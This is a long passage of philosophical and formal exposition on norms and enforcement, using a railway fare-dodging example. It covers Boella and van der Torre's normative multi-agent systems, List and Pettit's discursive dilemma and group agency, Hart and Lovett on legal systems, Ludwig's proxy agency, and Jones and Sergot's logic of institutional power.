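Now suppose the railway lowers the fine until the student minds it less than the fare. The railway's responses stay the same because its motivations haven't changed, but the student doesn't buy a ticket, so the railway fines her. She still has an obligation under the definition, which requires only that she would rather avoid the fine, however slightly. The railway enforces the norm every time, but the norm doesn't change her behaviour.

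Because the model has no probabilities, it can't directly represent the risk of a 60-euro fine when inspectors check only one ride in thirty. A modeller has to do the expected-value calculation outside the model to decide whether the student minds that risk more than the fare, then put the answer into the student's ranking.

Modelling a violation that the railway doesn't see requires a parameter for payment, because an authority's beliefs keep the old values of parameters it can't observe. Let *paid* be a parameter that becomes true when the student buys a ticket, and let the railway's goals refer to *paid* instead of *buy*. Suppose no inspector boards and the railway presumes that passengers have paid. It will still believe that the student has paid whatever she does, so it will find no violation, and it won't fine her because it desires not to fine. A student who knows this won't buy a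 ticket.

The opposite presumption doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an inspector does board, and the railway presumes that nobody has paid unless they can show a ticket. The student keeps her tickets on her phone, and she knows that the battery will die before the inspector reaches her. The railway will fine her whether or not she buys a ticket, and buying one would add the fare to the fine, so she still has no reason to buy. In both cases the railway's response doesn't depend on what she does, so the threat of a fine can't motivate her.

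### Selfish and respectful agents

So far the student has been selfish, ranking decisions only by her own desires and goals. Boella and van der Torre contrast her with a respectful agent, who tries to fulfil the normative system's goals before considering her own. For a respectful student, the railway's goal that passengers buy tickets is a direct reason to buy one, so she buys a ticket even if the fine is trivial. She also buys one if no inspector boards, because she knows whether she has paid even when the railway doesn't.

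The distinction comes from an agent architecture called BOID (beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires). BOID classifies agents by which of these prevail when they conflict. The 2005 paper adds a cooperative agent, who puts her group's goals before her own.

Agent types explain why two passengers may respond differently to the same fine, but they also make the model harder to refute, because a modeller can call a passenger respectful if she buys a ticket when nobody is checking and selfish if she doesn't. To predict her choice, he needs separate evidence of her type, such as whether she pays at an honesty box.

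### The game of making a norm

All these examples are violation games, abbreviated A:N by Boella and van der Torre, in which the agent moves and the normative system responds. In their norm-creation game, N:A:N, the system moves first. It decides whether to introduce a norm after predicting how the agent would act under it and how the system itself would then respond.

Suppose a ticket costs 3 euros, an inspector rides on every train, and the railway can introduce no fine, a fine of 2 euros or a fine of 60 euros. The student is selfish and compares only the amounts:

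- With no fine, she doesn't buy, and the railway's goal that she buys is unfulfilled.
- With a fine of 2 euros, she doesn't buy and the railway fines her, so its desire not to fine is unfulfilled as well.
- With a fine of 60 euros, she buys, and the railway has no unfulfilled motivations.

The railway therefore introduces the fine of 60 euros. Its goal that she buy a ticket matters here, because without it the railway would leave no goal unfulfilled by having no fine, and so would have no reason to introduce one. Boella and van der Torre accordingly describe recognising and sanctioning violations as subgoals that a system forms to achieve the goal behind the norm.

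The example also implies that a fine of 2 euros is worse for the railway than no fine. This follows from the ordering alone, because the small fine adds a disappointment without removing any. A real railway might like the small fine because it brings in money, but to capture this the modeller would have to include revenue among the railway's goals.

The system introduces a norm by changing its own goals. *Contracts in Multiagent Systems* shows how this can happen through belief rules. In its example, the signatures of a buyer and a seller count as creating a contract. The contract counts as adding new goals to the system, including that the buyer pay once the goods have shipped. It also adds a belief that a bill of lading, a document issued by a third party, is proof of shipment. If the buyer doesn't pay, the sanction may be to create another obligation, to pay double. Railway fines work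 in much the same way. The inspector usually creates an obligation to pay, which the student can also break, rather than taking the money from her directly.

The threat of a fine is credible because the norm gives the railway the goal of fining violators. In an ordinary game, without that goal, the student might expect the railway to let her off once she had ridden without a ticket, because it would lose more than it gained by fining her. Applying the model to an actual railway means assuming that officials will keep issuing fines even when they would rather not.

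### Obligations without a system that wants anything

The association between obligations and violations comes from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who proposed in 1958 to reduce the logic of obligation to the logic of necessity. On his definition, x is obligatory if and only if □(¬x → V), where □ means "necessarily" and V is the proposition that a violation has occurred or that a sanction is due. This definition requires no agent or goals, but it does require the assumption that V is avoidable. If V were necessarily true, □(¬x → V) would hold for every x, so buying a ticket and not buying one would both be obligatory. In Boella and van der Torre's model, the system's desire not to sanction has a similar role, because it keeps the system from fining everyone.

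The two accounts disagree about the student who rides without a ticket when no inspector boards. Anderson counts her as in violation because V follows from what she did, whereas Boella and van der Torre hold that there is no violation unless the system decides that there is one. Anderson's answer is closer to ordinary speech, in which a fare dodger who isn't caught has still broken the rule. But if V means an actual fine, his definition is false of any railway that ever fails to catch a fare dodger. The agent model can express both that the railway has recorded no violation and that its goal that she buy a ticket is unfulfilled.

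Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz offered another approach in 1996 for systems that a designer only partly controls. The designer programs some agents, which they call controllable, while the others pursue their own interests. The controllable agents can punish anyone who departs from the designer's standard. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, a controllable agent could defect against anyone who had defected before. It would do so even if this left it worse off, because it follows its program.

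On the railway, the inspectors would be the controllable agents. They would fine passengers because the designer had set them up to, and the only goals behind the fines would be the designer's. This description suits software well, but nobody programs human inspectors, who may not issue a fine because they are tired or feel sorry for a student with a dead phone.

Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, give the enforcer a choice. In their game, a player either complies or violates a norm, and an enforcer then rewards or punishes the player. The enforcer has norms of its own and breaks them by rewarding a violation or punishing compliance. With the payoffs that the paper chooses, the results are as follows, with the player's payoff first:

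| | Enforcer breaks its norms | Enforcer follows its norms |
|---|---|---|
| Player violates | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player complies | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The enforcer always does better by following its norms, and the player then does better by complying. This pair of choices is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither side could gain by changing its choice alone. If the enforcer is instead an inspector who hates arguments and would rather let free riders off than punish them, the student gets a payoff of 1 whether or not she buys a ticket, so she no longer loses anything by riding free.

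A system that declines to sanction a violation therefore doesn't have to be an agent, because an inspector with the wrong incentives produces the same result. A failure to recognise a violation is slightly harder to represent, because Grossi and colleagues label certain outcomes as violations in advance and let the enforcer decide only how to respond. But one could easily add a step in which the inspector decides whether the student's excuse is good enough.

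Constitutive norms can reduce the need to change other norms even without the agent model. Grossi and colleagues show that a designer can extend the label "violation" to a new kind of outcome, and that the existing enforcement norms then cover it without further changes. This has much the same benefit as the rule about inherited fields, but doesn't attribute a belief to anything.

### Officials all the way up

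A model made up only of officials must explain why the officials enforce the norms. One can add norms for inspectors, but those norms need enforcement too, perhaps by supervisors, who need norms of their own. Grossi and colleagues conclude that this series never ends unless some level makes violations impossible, as a locked gate does, or makes the sanction automatic. They also report Boella and van der Torre's argument that the series can end if the enforcers watch each other and don't cooperate.

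The agent model doesn't avoid this problem. *Policy Management* divides a normative system into a chain of authorities, each watching the one below. It writes V₁,₂(¬x) for agent 2's act of treating ¬x as a violation by agent 1. Since this is an act, a higher authority can oblige agent 2 to perform it or to refrain from it. The chain stops at an authority that nobody watches, and the model takes that authority's goals as given. A model that treats the whole railway as one agent takes goals as given a step earlier, when it assumes that the railway prefers punishing violations to avoiding the cost of a fine.

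Looking at the chain can also explain leniency that would otherwise seem arbitrary. In one of the paper's examples, a provider forbids a user to download a file and would normally punish her for doing so. But the community's central authority obliges the provider to let her have it and would treat any punishment as a violation by the provider. The provider's best decision is to do nothing, and the user foresees this and downloads the file. A model of only the user and the provider would not explain why the provider didn't enforce its own rule.

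A model of the officials predicts whether the student will get a fine at least as well as a model of the railway as an agent, although it takes more work to build. The agent model has a clearer advantage in explaining why the norm exists. In the game of Grossi and colleagues, neither the player nor the enforcer wants the norm followed for its own sake. Only a "social designer", who stands outside the game and sets the payoffs, wants that. A piece of software usually has such a designer, but a railway's fare rules may be the work of several generations of managers who disagreed with one another. The agent model lets an analyst write down "passengers should buy tickets" as a goal without deciding whose goal it is. Without the system's goal, the analyst would have to add the people who set the fine and give each of them reasons for choosing 60 euros. One manager may have wanted revenue and another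 quieter carriages, and the fine might be a compromise that neither would have chosen alone.

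## The view that a legal system can be a real group agent

If several managers settle on a fine by compromise, that is weak evidence that the railway has a goal of its own, since each manager can explain why he gave way. Christian List and Philip Pettit have a stronger argument. They show that even if each member of a group has consistent views, the group may have to adopt a view that most members reject to keep its own views consistent. They infer that some organised groups are literally agents, and the political theorist Frank Lovett extends this to legal systems.

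### What a group needs to be an agent

*Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) defines an intentional agent as something with states that serve as its beliefs, states that serve as its goals, and the ability to pursue those goals in line with its beliefs and in response to new information. This definition is functional, since it depends on what a state does and not on what it consists of. A database entry showing that fare dodging has doubled on one line could count as a railway's belief if such entries reliably change where the railway sends inspectors.

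List accepts that even a thermostat can be interpreted as meeting these conditions. It is harder to show that a group meets them in its own right. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that talk of a group's attitudes is always an indirect way of talking about its members. On his view, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most industrial workers are. List thinks Quinton may be right about the working class but not about organised collectives such as firms, courts and states.

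According to Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, the organisation must first give the group purposive flexibility, the capacity to pursue its goals by different means as circumstances change. A simple robot that sets bottles upright has this capacity because it adjusts to each bottle's size, shape and position. A sunflower that turns towards the sun lacks it. Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child also lack it as a group, because although they act together, the way they are organised does not determine what they would have done if there had been a life raft.

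The members must also knowingly go along with their parts, but they needn't be glad to. Pettit's example is a worker who takes a job to avoid starving. This condition distinguishes human groups from beehives, and an inspector who doesn't care about fares can easily meet it.

Next, the members need a spokesperson to follow. Pettit takes this idea from Thomas Hobbes, who described a group that authorises one person to speak for it. What the spokesperson says settles what the group thinks, rather than reporting what it already thought, because the members have accepted that they will act on her words. If a railway's board announces that tickets on phones are valid, nobody has to check whether the railway believes it.

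Pettit grants that a group with a dictator might just be one powerful person with many helpers. He therefore holds that a true group agent has to construct its voice from its members' views. Once it has a voice, it can also make commitments. A railway that promises refunds for late trains can't later excuse itself by saying it misread its own intentions, because the promise settled what they were.

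Hobbes thought that majority voting could supply the voice. Pettit disagrees because of a problem that legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges.

### Three judges and one contract

Suppose the student sues the railway for cancelling a train she had paid for. By law, the railway is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the railway broke it. Judge A thinks the contract was valid but allowed cancellations. Judge B thinks the railway would have broken the contract if there had been one, but that the student bought her ticket from someone with no right to sell it. Judge C sides with the student on both points. This gives the pattern of votes in List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*:

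| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | no | no |
| Judge B | no | yes | no |
| Judge C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but a court that adopted the majority's answer to each of the three questions would hold that the railway had broken a valid contract and was not liable, which the law rules out.

If the court votes on the first two questions and settles the third by applying the law to the results, the student wins. If it votes only on liability, she loses, even though no judge has changed his mind. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, because a group has to choose between following its members' votes on every question and being consistent.

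A group can even commit itself to something that all its members oppose. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss is bearable. Each worker accepts two of these points and rejects a different one, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three workers accept each point, so a majority vote on the points commits the company to the sacrifice.

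### What the impossibility theorem assumes

Perhaps a cleverer voting rule could avoid the problem. List and Pettit prove that no rule can do so if it meets three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule gives a result for every possible combination of the members' judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are rational.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which judgments, so nobody's vote has special weight.
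- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a statement depends only on the members' judgments on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

Judgments are rational here if they are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Completeness means accepting either the statement or its negation, for each statement at issue. Deductive closure means accepting whatever follows from the statements one accepts. According to the theorem, no rule that meets the three conditions always produces rational group judgments. The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge two independent statements, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation.

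The three judges show why. Let P be "the contract was valid" and Q be "the railway broke it". Exactly two judges accept each of P, Q and ¬(P ∧ Q). Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the court must accept all three statements or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept P ∧ Q, which entails P, a statement it has not accepted. Universal domain prevents the rule from excluding this case.

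A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the requirements. The judges could keep talking until their views converged, which gives up universal domain. They could let the presiding judge decide, which gives up anonymity. They could vote on validity and breach and deduce liability from the results, which gives up systematicity. They could also accept only statements with very strong support, which gives up completeness. List and Pettit report that when three questions are at issue, any threshold above two-thirds guarantees consistency. A court of three would then need unanimity, so the judges in the example would decide nothing.

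A group therefore has to hold a view its majority rejects only if its members keep disagreeing in this pattern and it must answer every question. The majority's answers are then inconsistent, so any consistent set of answers must include at least one that the majority rejects.

Pettit recommends a straw vote. The members vote on each question, check the result against their earlier votes and, if they find a conflict, discuss which vote to give up. The court might then hold that the railway is liable, that it did not break the contract or that there was no contract. Pettit credits such a group with "a mind of its own" because the members' votes don't determine which of these it chooses.

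### How much the dilemma proves

An inconsistent set of majority views isn't always a problem. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, imagines a television station that asks three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace one of two programmes. Most want the diving in place of one of them, but most want to keep the first programme and most want to keep the second. The viewers haven't contradicted themselves, because a different pair makes up each majority. The station has a scheduling problem, but the viewers would share it only if they bought the station together.

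The judges have to issue an order together, but they could do so by voting on liability alone and leaving each judge to give his own reasons. The court would then have no collective view about the contract, and its order would match what most of its members think about liability. The argument that the court has a mind separate from those of its members therefore depends on the court having to give reasons as a court.

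Many courts have to stay consistent with their earlier rulings, because the reasons they gave bind later decisions. If a court has held that tickets bought from resellers make valid contracts, it can't easily treat the next passenger's resold ticket as worthless, even if most of its present judges would like to. List and Pettit make a similar point about a political party that promises in January to lower taxes and in June to raise defence spending. When its members vote in September on whether to cut other spending, the earlier votes limit what they can consistently decide.

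Members can also vote strategically. Suppose the court votes only on validity and breach, and Judge A foresees that the student will win. He can vote that the contract was invalid even though he thinks it was valid. Validity then loses by two votes to one, and the railway isn't liable, which is the result two of the three judges wanted. An observer who took the verdict as evidence that the court has a mind of its own would have missed A's strategic vote.

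Even without strategic voting, the judges' votes and the procedure they followed can explain the verdict. List and Pettit don't deny this. They hold that a group's attitudes depend entirely on what its members think and do, but that nobody can infer the group's attitudes from the members' attitudes one question at a time. This modest independence gives a lawyer a good reason to study a court's past rulings as well as its judges' opinions, though a sceptic could accept that reason without believing that the court is an agent in addition to its judges.

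### From a court to a legal system

Unlike a court, which is a small group with a single task, a legal system involves thousands of officials, many of whom never meet. *In Defense of the Practice Theory* (Lovett 2019) defines a legal system as a set of human institutions that can create and apply legal norms in an ongoing and reliable way. A legislature creates a norm when it tells people to pay their taxes, and a judge applies the norm when she uses it to decide a case. Lovett argues that the challenge of setting up such a system is the challenge of setting up a group agent, so people have somehow set one up wherever there is law.

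The officials are organised by what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called a rule of recognition. It picks out the features that make a proposed rule one of the group's rules, such as having passed through parliament. Without a rule of recognition, a judge who followed parliament and a judge who followed the bishop could reach opposite verdicts on the same fare dodger, and neither would be making a legal mistake. *In Defense of Hart* quotes Hart's point that such a rule makes the group's rules no longer just "a discrete unconnected set".

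According to Hart's practice theory, law is possible because officials observe such rules, and each official does so partly because the others do. Lovett makes the condition stricter by requiring that the others' conformity be a sufficient reason for each official to conform. A judge who thinks parliament is foolish will then still apply its statutes because the other judges in her country do.

Pettit's conditions fit this picture well. Officials use the rule of recognition to identify whose words settle what the group requires, so the rule authorises a voice, and officials knowingly go along with it. Legislatures can amend a law that isn't working, and higher courts can resolve conflicts between lower ones, which is roughly the consistency check that Pettit's straw vote provides. The rule also explains why the agent, if there is one, isn't simply the ruler. Lovett points out that the theory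 of Hobbes and later John Austin, which traces law to a sovereign's commands, can't explain how a legal system limits its sovereign or survives a change of sovereign.

The fit is weakest for goals. Suppose one parliament makes the railway lower its fares, the next makes it raise them, and the courts faithfully enforce both laws. The system has created and applied norms reliably, but it is hard to name anything it has been trying to achieve. This doesn't refute Lovett, because Pettit allows a group's goals to change, as a person's do. But it suggests that reliable lawmaking shows only that a legal system is organised well enough to have goals. One would have to identify those goals by looking at what the system keeps adjusting its behaviour to bring about.

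### The rules and the people who apply them

Lovett's argument is about officials and their procedures, so it might show that a court or a state is an agent without showing that its body of rules is one. Mellin (2023), in *The Unplanned Nature of Law*, takes up the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro's distinction between a legal system as a system of rules, which consists of norms, and a legal system as an organisation, which consists of people. Inferring that the rules have goals because the organisation is an agent confuses these two meanings.

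Mellin also thinks that legal philosophers know too little about the organisation. They often use groups of officials to explain how law comes into being, but they rarely analyse what these groups are. Shapiro tried to fill this gap by treating them as organisations for social planning. Mellin rejects his account and suggests starting again from Brian Epstein's work on the nature of groups and Raimo Tuomela's account of group action. She mentions an unresolved dispute about whether a legal system's true authors are its officials or the citizens who delegate powers to them. If citizens belong to the group, the fare dodger is a member of the agent that fines her.

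In *What Are Institutional Groups?*, Garcia-Godinez gives a more detailed account of such groups. He argues that an institutional group exists when people fill the roles in a formal structure, where each role carries rights, duties and powers. People who play football in the street every other weekend are an informal group, but they become an institutional one when they found a club with official rules about who can join. The club is distinct from its members, since it survives when they leave, and from its structure, since a structure that nobody fills can't do anything.

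Garcia-Godinez holds that institutional groups can act intentionally, and his account is close to Kirk Ludwig's theory of collective action. He doesn't go as far as List and Pettit, and says he does not mean to support the view that groups have minds. He distinguishes these groups from institutions, which he regards as practices that the groups carry on. On this view, a family court can act, whereas marriage is something that courts, registrars and couples do. He would therefore agree that a body of rules is not an agent, even when the group that maintains it can act.

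Lovett has a fair reply to the objection, because his definition refers to the institutions that create and apply norms, not to the norms themselves. Boella and van der Torre's normative system also includes its legislators and judges, or at least their roles. The rules could then belong to the agent as a person's settled policies belong to her. A vegetarian's policy of avoiding meat, for example, is not an agent, but it is part of how she decides what to eat.

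The reply preserves the claim that a legal order can be an agent, but not the further claim that its obligations are its goals. States keep prohibitions in their codes that they no longer enforce, and they may also have goals that oblige nobody, such as winning a border dispute. If a state is a group agent, one has to establish case by case whether it is pursuing what its laws require.

### Who does the organising

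Pettit writes that group agents are "made, not born", and Townsend asks who makes them. To become an agent, a collection of people must start to reason as a group, for instance by checking its votes for consistency, but it seems that only a group agent could do this. Townsend compares the puzzle to Hegel's question of who should frame a people's constitution. Separate individuals lack the unity that a constitution presupposes, while people who already have that unity have a constitution of a kind and don't need to frame one.

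Pettit answers that individuals can act jointly without being a group agent, as the people on the beach do. Each of them intends that they achieve something together and intends to do his part, because he believes the others have similar intentions. All of this is common knowledge among them. A dozen people could found a court in the same way, by jointly adopting goals, choosing procedures for forming judgments and deciding who will act on those judgments. No group agent has to exist until the procedures are running.

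Townsend doesn't think this works. He argues that people who reason for a group stop acting as agents in their own right and become part of the group's machinery, and that nobody can intend to play such a part. He compares this to the case of a man who hopes to discover by accident that his partner is having an affair. The man can wish for this, but he can't intend it, because if he did anything to bring it about, the discovery would no longer be accidental.

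The comparison seems strained. The man's own effort defeats his plan, but a judge can try to follow a precedent she dislikes and succeed. She knows what she is doing, could resign, and may have sworn in advance to do this. She fits Pettit's later condition that members must knowingly go along with the group.

Hart's theory also makes the puzzle less pressing for legal systems, because nobody has to enact a rule of recognition. Suppose a few judges begin to defer to an assembly's decisions, others copy them because consistent verdicts save trouble, and after fifty years a judge who ignores the assembly is making a mistake. The group never had to decide to become a group. It is vague when the agent began to exist, but it is also vague when a child becomes an agent.

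Townsend tentatively suggests that recognition by others helps to make a group an agent, because being an agent partly consists in having obligations and entitlements, and these depend on how others treat it. The suggestion has some merit, since people who keep suing a railway, writing to it and holding it to its promises give its staff a reason to keep its answers consistent. But this recognition affects the railway through its staff, and if they ignored every letter, receiving them would not make the railway any more of an agent.

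### Rights and responsibilities

If some groups are agents, it may seem that they can deserve blame and have rights. List holds that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it can make moral judgments about its choices and act on them, has access to the information it needs, and has enough freedom and control. He thinks a well-organised group could meet these conditions. One of his examples of harm by a collective is the Windrush scandal, in which a change in British immigration policy infringed the rights of many legal residents. In such a case, each official may have behaved reasonably in the circumstances, so blaming individuals would leave much of the harm unaccounted for.

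For List, the case for blaming a group has to rest on the group's meeting the conditions for responsibility, not on how bad it would be if nobody were responsible. Some harms, such as injuries in a freak stampede, may be nobody's fault. A legal system may meet the conditions only in part. It can usually get the information it needs, for example by hearing evidence, but its procedures may not leave room for it to be guided by a moral judgment.

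In *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012), Rachael Briggs separates two claims that List and Pettit make. The first is that group agents are fit to bear legal rights and responsibilities. Briggs thinks List and Pettit can draw support for this from the philosophy of mind, where many philosophers also deny that attitudes can be reduced to something more basic. The second is that people morally ought to grant groups such rights and responsibilities, though fewer rights than individuals have. Briggs objects to what List and Pettit say about the value of doing so.

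The distinction is useful because a group can be fit to be held responsible even when holding it responsible has little value. Suppose a legal system is fit to bear blame for wrongly deporting someone. Fining the state would take money from taxpayers, perhaps including the person it deported, and might not change how officials work. Whether the fine is worthwhile depends on its effects, not on the metaphysics of groups. List and Pettit can reply that liability gives an organisation a reason to repair its procedures, which is plausible for a ferry company that could go bankrupt but less so for a state that can raise taxes.

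Group agents' rights are harder to justify than their responsibilities. List himself gives "a qualified negative answer" to the question of whether responsible groups should therefore have rights of their own. So one can accept that a legal order is an agent without concluding that repealing many of its statutes wrongs it.

### Legal orders, railways and etiquette

The legal order of a state with a working legislature and courts is the best candidate for a real group agent. Its officials share a rule of recognition, it can respond to situations its founders never imagined, and it has bodies that can notice and remove contradictions. It can also bind itself, for instance by treaty. Pettit says that states operate as group agents.

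Not every state would meet the conditions for group agency, because they concern how officials actually behave. If the courts ignore the legislature and the police ignore both, there may be several group agents but no single one that includes them all. Lampert (2021), in *Persons, Agents, and Machines*, describes a stricter standard from the political philosopher Arthur Applbaum, who holds that a state can legitimately rule free moral agents only if it is itself a free moral agent. On that view, most states don't qualify.

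Etiquette clearly fails to qualify as a group agent. It has norms, which people enforce by giving cold looks and withholding invitations, but it has no rule of recognition to settle whether people may answer a phone at dinner, and no court to hear the case. The writer of a handbook on manners can describe the custom or try to change it, but her readers haven't authorised her to decide it. If hosts in one town expect guests to arrive on time and hosts in the next expect them to be late, nobody has the job of removing the conflict, and nobody needs to, since etiquette doesn't have to issue an order. Customs do change with circumstances, but only because many people separately adjust what they do.

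The company that runs a railway has a board, procedures and commitments, so it is probably a group agent. But the police help enforce its rules, and whether the company and the police form one agent depends on whether a common authority can settle disputes between them. If a national legal order provides that authority, the agent that removes the student from the train may be the state, with the railway company as part of it for that purpose. A private company would then be part of the state whenever its inspectors called the police, which is an odd result for a theory that aims to count agents literally.

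## The view that only people act, on an institution's behalf

If neither a railway company nor the police is an agent, nobody has to decide whether they form one agent or two. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, explains how an organisation can act even though people do everything that gets done. When a railway fines a student, some people have created the post of inspector, some have appointed a man to it, many more accept his authority, and he fills in the form. It is still true that the railway fined her, but that sentence describes what these people did, not an act by a further agent.

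### From the inspector's pen to the railway's fine

The inspector's act counts as the railway's only if he holds a post with the power to fine passengers who have no ticket. Someone entitled to fill the post must have appointed him, and other people, including passengers, clerks and judges, must recognise that he holds it. He must also stay within its limits. If he fines the student for talking too loudly, which the fare rules don't cover, the fine doesn't count as the railway's. A passenger who has bought a convincing uniform can't fine her either, even if he fills in the form correctly.

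Ludwig calls this proxy agency. One person's act counts as the act of another person or group that authorised it. The people the proxy deals with must also be able to tell that the proxy is acting for someone else. If the inspector travels in plain clothes and shows no badge, the student has no reason to treat his demand for 60 euros as the railway's.

The simplest case in Ludwig's *The Social Construction of Legal Norms* (2020) is a club that wants to commit itself in public. The members could read a statement to their audience, one word each, but it is much easier to choose one member and let the audience know that her words will commit them all. This gives the club a spokesperson without adding an extra member who does the committing.

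### Why Ludwig finds no further agent

Ludwig builds on Searle's account of money. Money can serve its function only if people accept that it has that function, and Searle calls this kind of function a status function. A saw, by contrast, can cut down a tree even if the people using it don't know what it is. The post of inspector also depends on acceptance, but unlike money, it requires its holder to do something. Ludwig calls such a post a status role.

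He explains collective acceptance through individual intentions rather than a collective mind. The rules of chess define what a king does, but not which object is the king. Two travellers can play with bottle caps on a checked tablecloth if each intends to treat the same cap as the white king, and likewise for the other pieces. Their acceptance consists of these matching intentions. Similarly, people accept the post of inspector by being ready to treat whoever holds it as an inspector.

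On Ludwig's view, the student's fine has many agents, all of them people, including some who have never met her. When a crowd surrounds a house, each person's standing there is part of surrounding it, so Ludwig counts each of them as a *constitutive* agent of the event, not merely a cause of it. Those who authorise the inspector likewise do part of fining the student, and he takes the last step.

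The fine was at the inspector's discretion, and nobody else at the railway had heard of the student when he fined her. Ludwig gives the similar example of a club that leaves hiring to its president. When the president hires John Smith, the club hires him, although the members shared only an intention to hire staff. In the same way, "the railway intentionally fined her" can mean that the people behind the railway intended inspectors to fine free riders, or that the inspector intended to fine this student. Neither reading requires an intention that belongs to the railway but to no person in it.

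This is harder to see in English because we say both that the inspector fines someone and that the railway does. Similarly, we say that the United States declares war when Congress does. "Arrest" is different, because although police officers act as the citizens' proxies, we say that the officer arrested the suspect, not that the citizens did. It is also clearer when the part and the whole take different verbs. The Senate ratifies a treaty and the United States enters into it, so nobody imagines two acts of the same kind, one small and one large.

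This account explains how an institution can act without assuming that group agents exist. That counts against group agents only if they aren't needed for anything else. List and Pettit could accept most of the account, since they hold that a group's attitudes depend entirely on its members. Their discursive dilemma is about how a group forms its judgments, which is a separate question from how it authorises someone to announce them.

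### Powers that no individual had before

Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, builds on Ludwig's account but argues that proxy agency reduces to neither individual nor group agency. When a man sells his house through an estate agent, he authorises the sale and she carries it out. Both take part intentionally, but they don't form a group agent, and the owner is still the author of the sale. This much is compatible with the view that only people act, because the owner and the estate agent are both people.

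Two of Garcia-Godinez's conditions raise more problems for that view. He requires the principal, whom the proxy acts for, to be an agent. He also holds that a principal can authorise only what it has the standing to do itself, so a man can't authorise the sale of his neighbour's house. No shareholder or manager is personally entitled to fine passengers, so it is unclear how any of them could pass that power to an inspector. It would be simpler to say that the railway has the power and is therefore an agent.

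Ludwig can answer that people can together create powers that none of them had before. Two people who accept the rules of chess, for example, give each other the ability to checkmate, which nobody has outside the game. Likewise, people who accept a legal system can create a power to fine, and a legislature they have authorised can give it to a railway company, whose managers give it to inspectors. Ludwig calls such a series a chain of authorisation. This seems a good answer, and it means that Garcia-Godinez's condition supports group agents only if one already assumes that the principal is a single thing and not many people.

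The chain also raises the question of whom the inspector represents. Ludwig holds that judges, legislators and police are proxies for the citizens who accept the legal system, not just for an organisation of officials. He therefore takes the citizens to be the legal system's authors, a point that Mellin notes is disputed. If the student is such a citizen, the inspector's power to fine her comes partly from her. She may well want inspectors to fine free riders even while she hopes to avoid a fine herself, so this is less strange than it sounds.

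But not everyone has agreed to the arrangements. A prisoner of war has a role with rules attached, but his captors impose it on him, and he obeys only because of what they will do if he doesn't. Ludwig thinks that people who obey a regime purely from fear are in much the same position. He also gives the example of a court-appointed guardian who manages a child's property. The guardian acts in the child's name, but we don't say that the child buys or sells anything, because the child authorised nobody. By the same reasoning, officials in a country where most people obey only from fear act for the minority who support the regime, even if they claim to act for the nation.

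### Recognition and its effects

In *The cognitive and behavioral mediation of institutions* (2006), Luca Tummolini and Cristiano Castelfranchi place more weight on the people who respond to an official's act. They argue that participants treat one person's act as an institutional action, although it is in fact a collective action that has its effects only because many people recognise it and behave accordingly. In their view, the person has a conventional power that comes from a sort of collective permission.

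The inspector's form doesn't move any money by itself. The student comes to owe 60 euros because a clerk will enter the fine in the records, someone will send a reminder, and a judge would uphold the claim. If all these people ignored the form, the inspector couldn't make up for it by trying harder. Because he holds the post, they can act on the form without finding out who he is. Tummolini and Castelfranchi accordingly describe institutions as coordination artifacts, meaning tools for fitting people's actions together, and roles as the artifacts that assign conventional powers.

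This emphasis on recognition could imply that an impostor has real powers. Suppose the man with the bought uniform takes 60 euros from the student, and everyone in the carriage believes him. On Ludwig's account, the railway hasn't fined her, because nobody authorised him. If only recognition mattered, he would seem to have had an inspector's power until he got off the train. A defender of the recognition account can reply that the relevant people include clerks and judges, who would reject the fine. But they would reject it because they would find no record of his appointment. So authorisation determines whose acts people should recognise, and their recognition gives those acts their effects.

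Calling the fine a collective action is also a stretch if that implies a shared aim. The clerk who enters it the next morning may have no interest in fares and no idea who the student is. If a collective action only requires that the result depend on many people's contributions, the student also takes part when she pays. That isn't absurd, since collecting a fine usually takes some cooperation from the person who owes it.

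### A logic of institutional power

Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot gave a formal account of such powers in 1996. Sergot distinguishes a power in this sense from both permission and practical possibility. The logician David Makinson gives the example of a person who has the power to marry a couple but may have neither the permission nor the opportunity to do so. On the railway, an inspector whose manager has told him not to fine anyone during a festival may still be able to issue a valid fine.

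The central formula is EₓA ⇒ₛ EₛB. EₓA means that person x sees to it that A, and ⇒ₛ means "counts in institution s as". If x is the inspector, s is the railway, A is that the form is signed, and B is that the student owes 60 euros, the formula means that the inspector's signing of the form counts in the railway as guaranteeing that the railway makes the student owe 60 euros.

Jones and Sergot allow several inferences from rules of this kind:

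- If signing the form counts as recording an offence and also counts as creating a debt, it counts as doing both.
- If signing a paper form counts as a fine, and confirming it on a handheld device does too, then doing one or the other counts as a fine.
- If signing the form counts as issuing a fine, and issuing a fine counts as creating a debt, then signing the form counts as creating a debt.

The last of these, transitivity, is the most controversial, as Grossi and Jones note in their survey of such logics.

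The logic of "counts as" must also exclude other inferences that look harmless. In ordinary logic, "if A then B" entails "if A then B or C". But the inspector's signature doesn't count as making it the case that either the student owes 60 euros or the timetable has changed. More importantly, one can't freely add conditions to the "if" part of a rule. Suppose a passenger talks the inspector into signing. Whenever the passenger sees to it that the inspector signs, the inspector signs, so adding conditions freely would make the passenger's persuasion count as fining the student too. Jones and Sergot reject this result. The fine is valid, but the passenger had no power to impose it.

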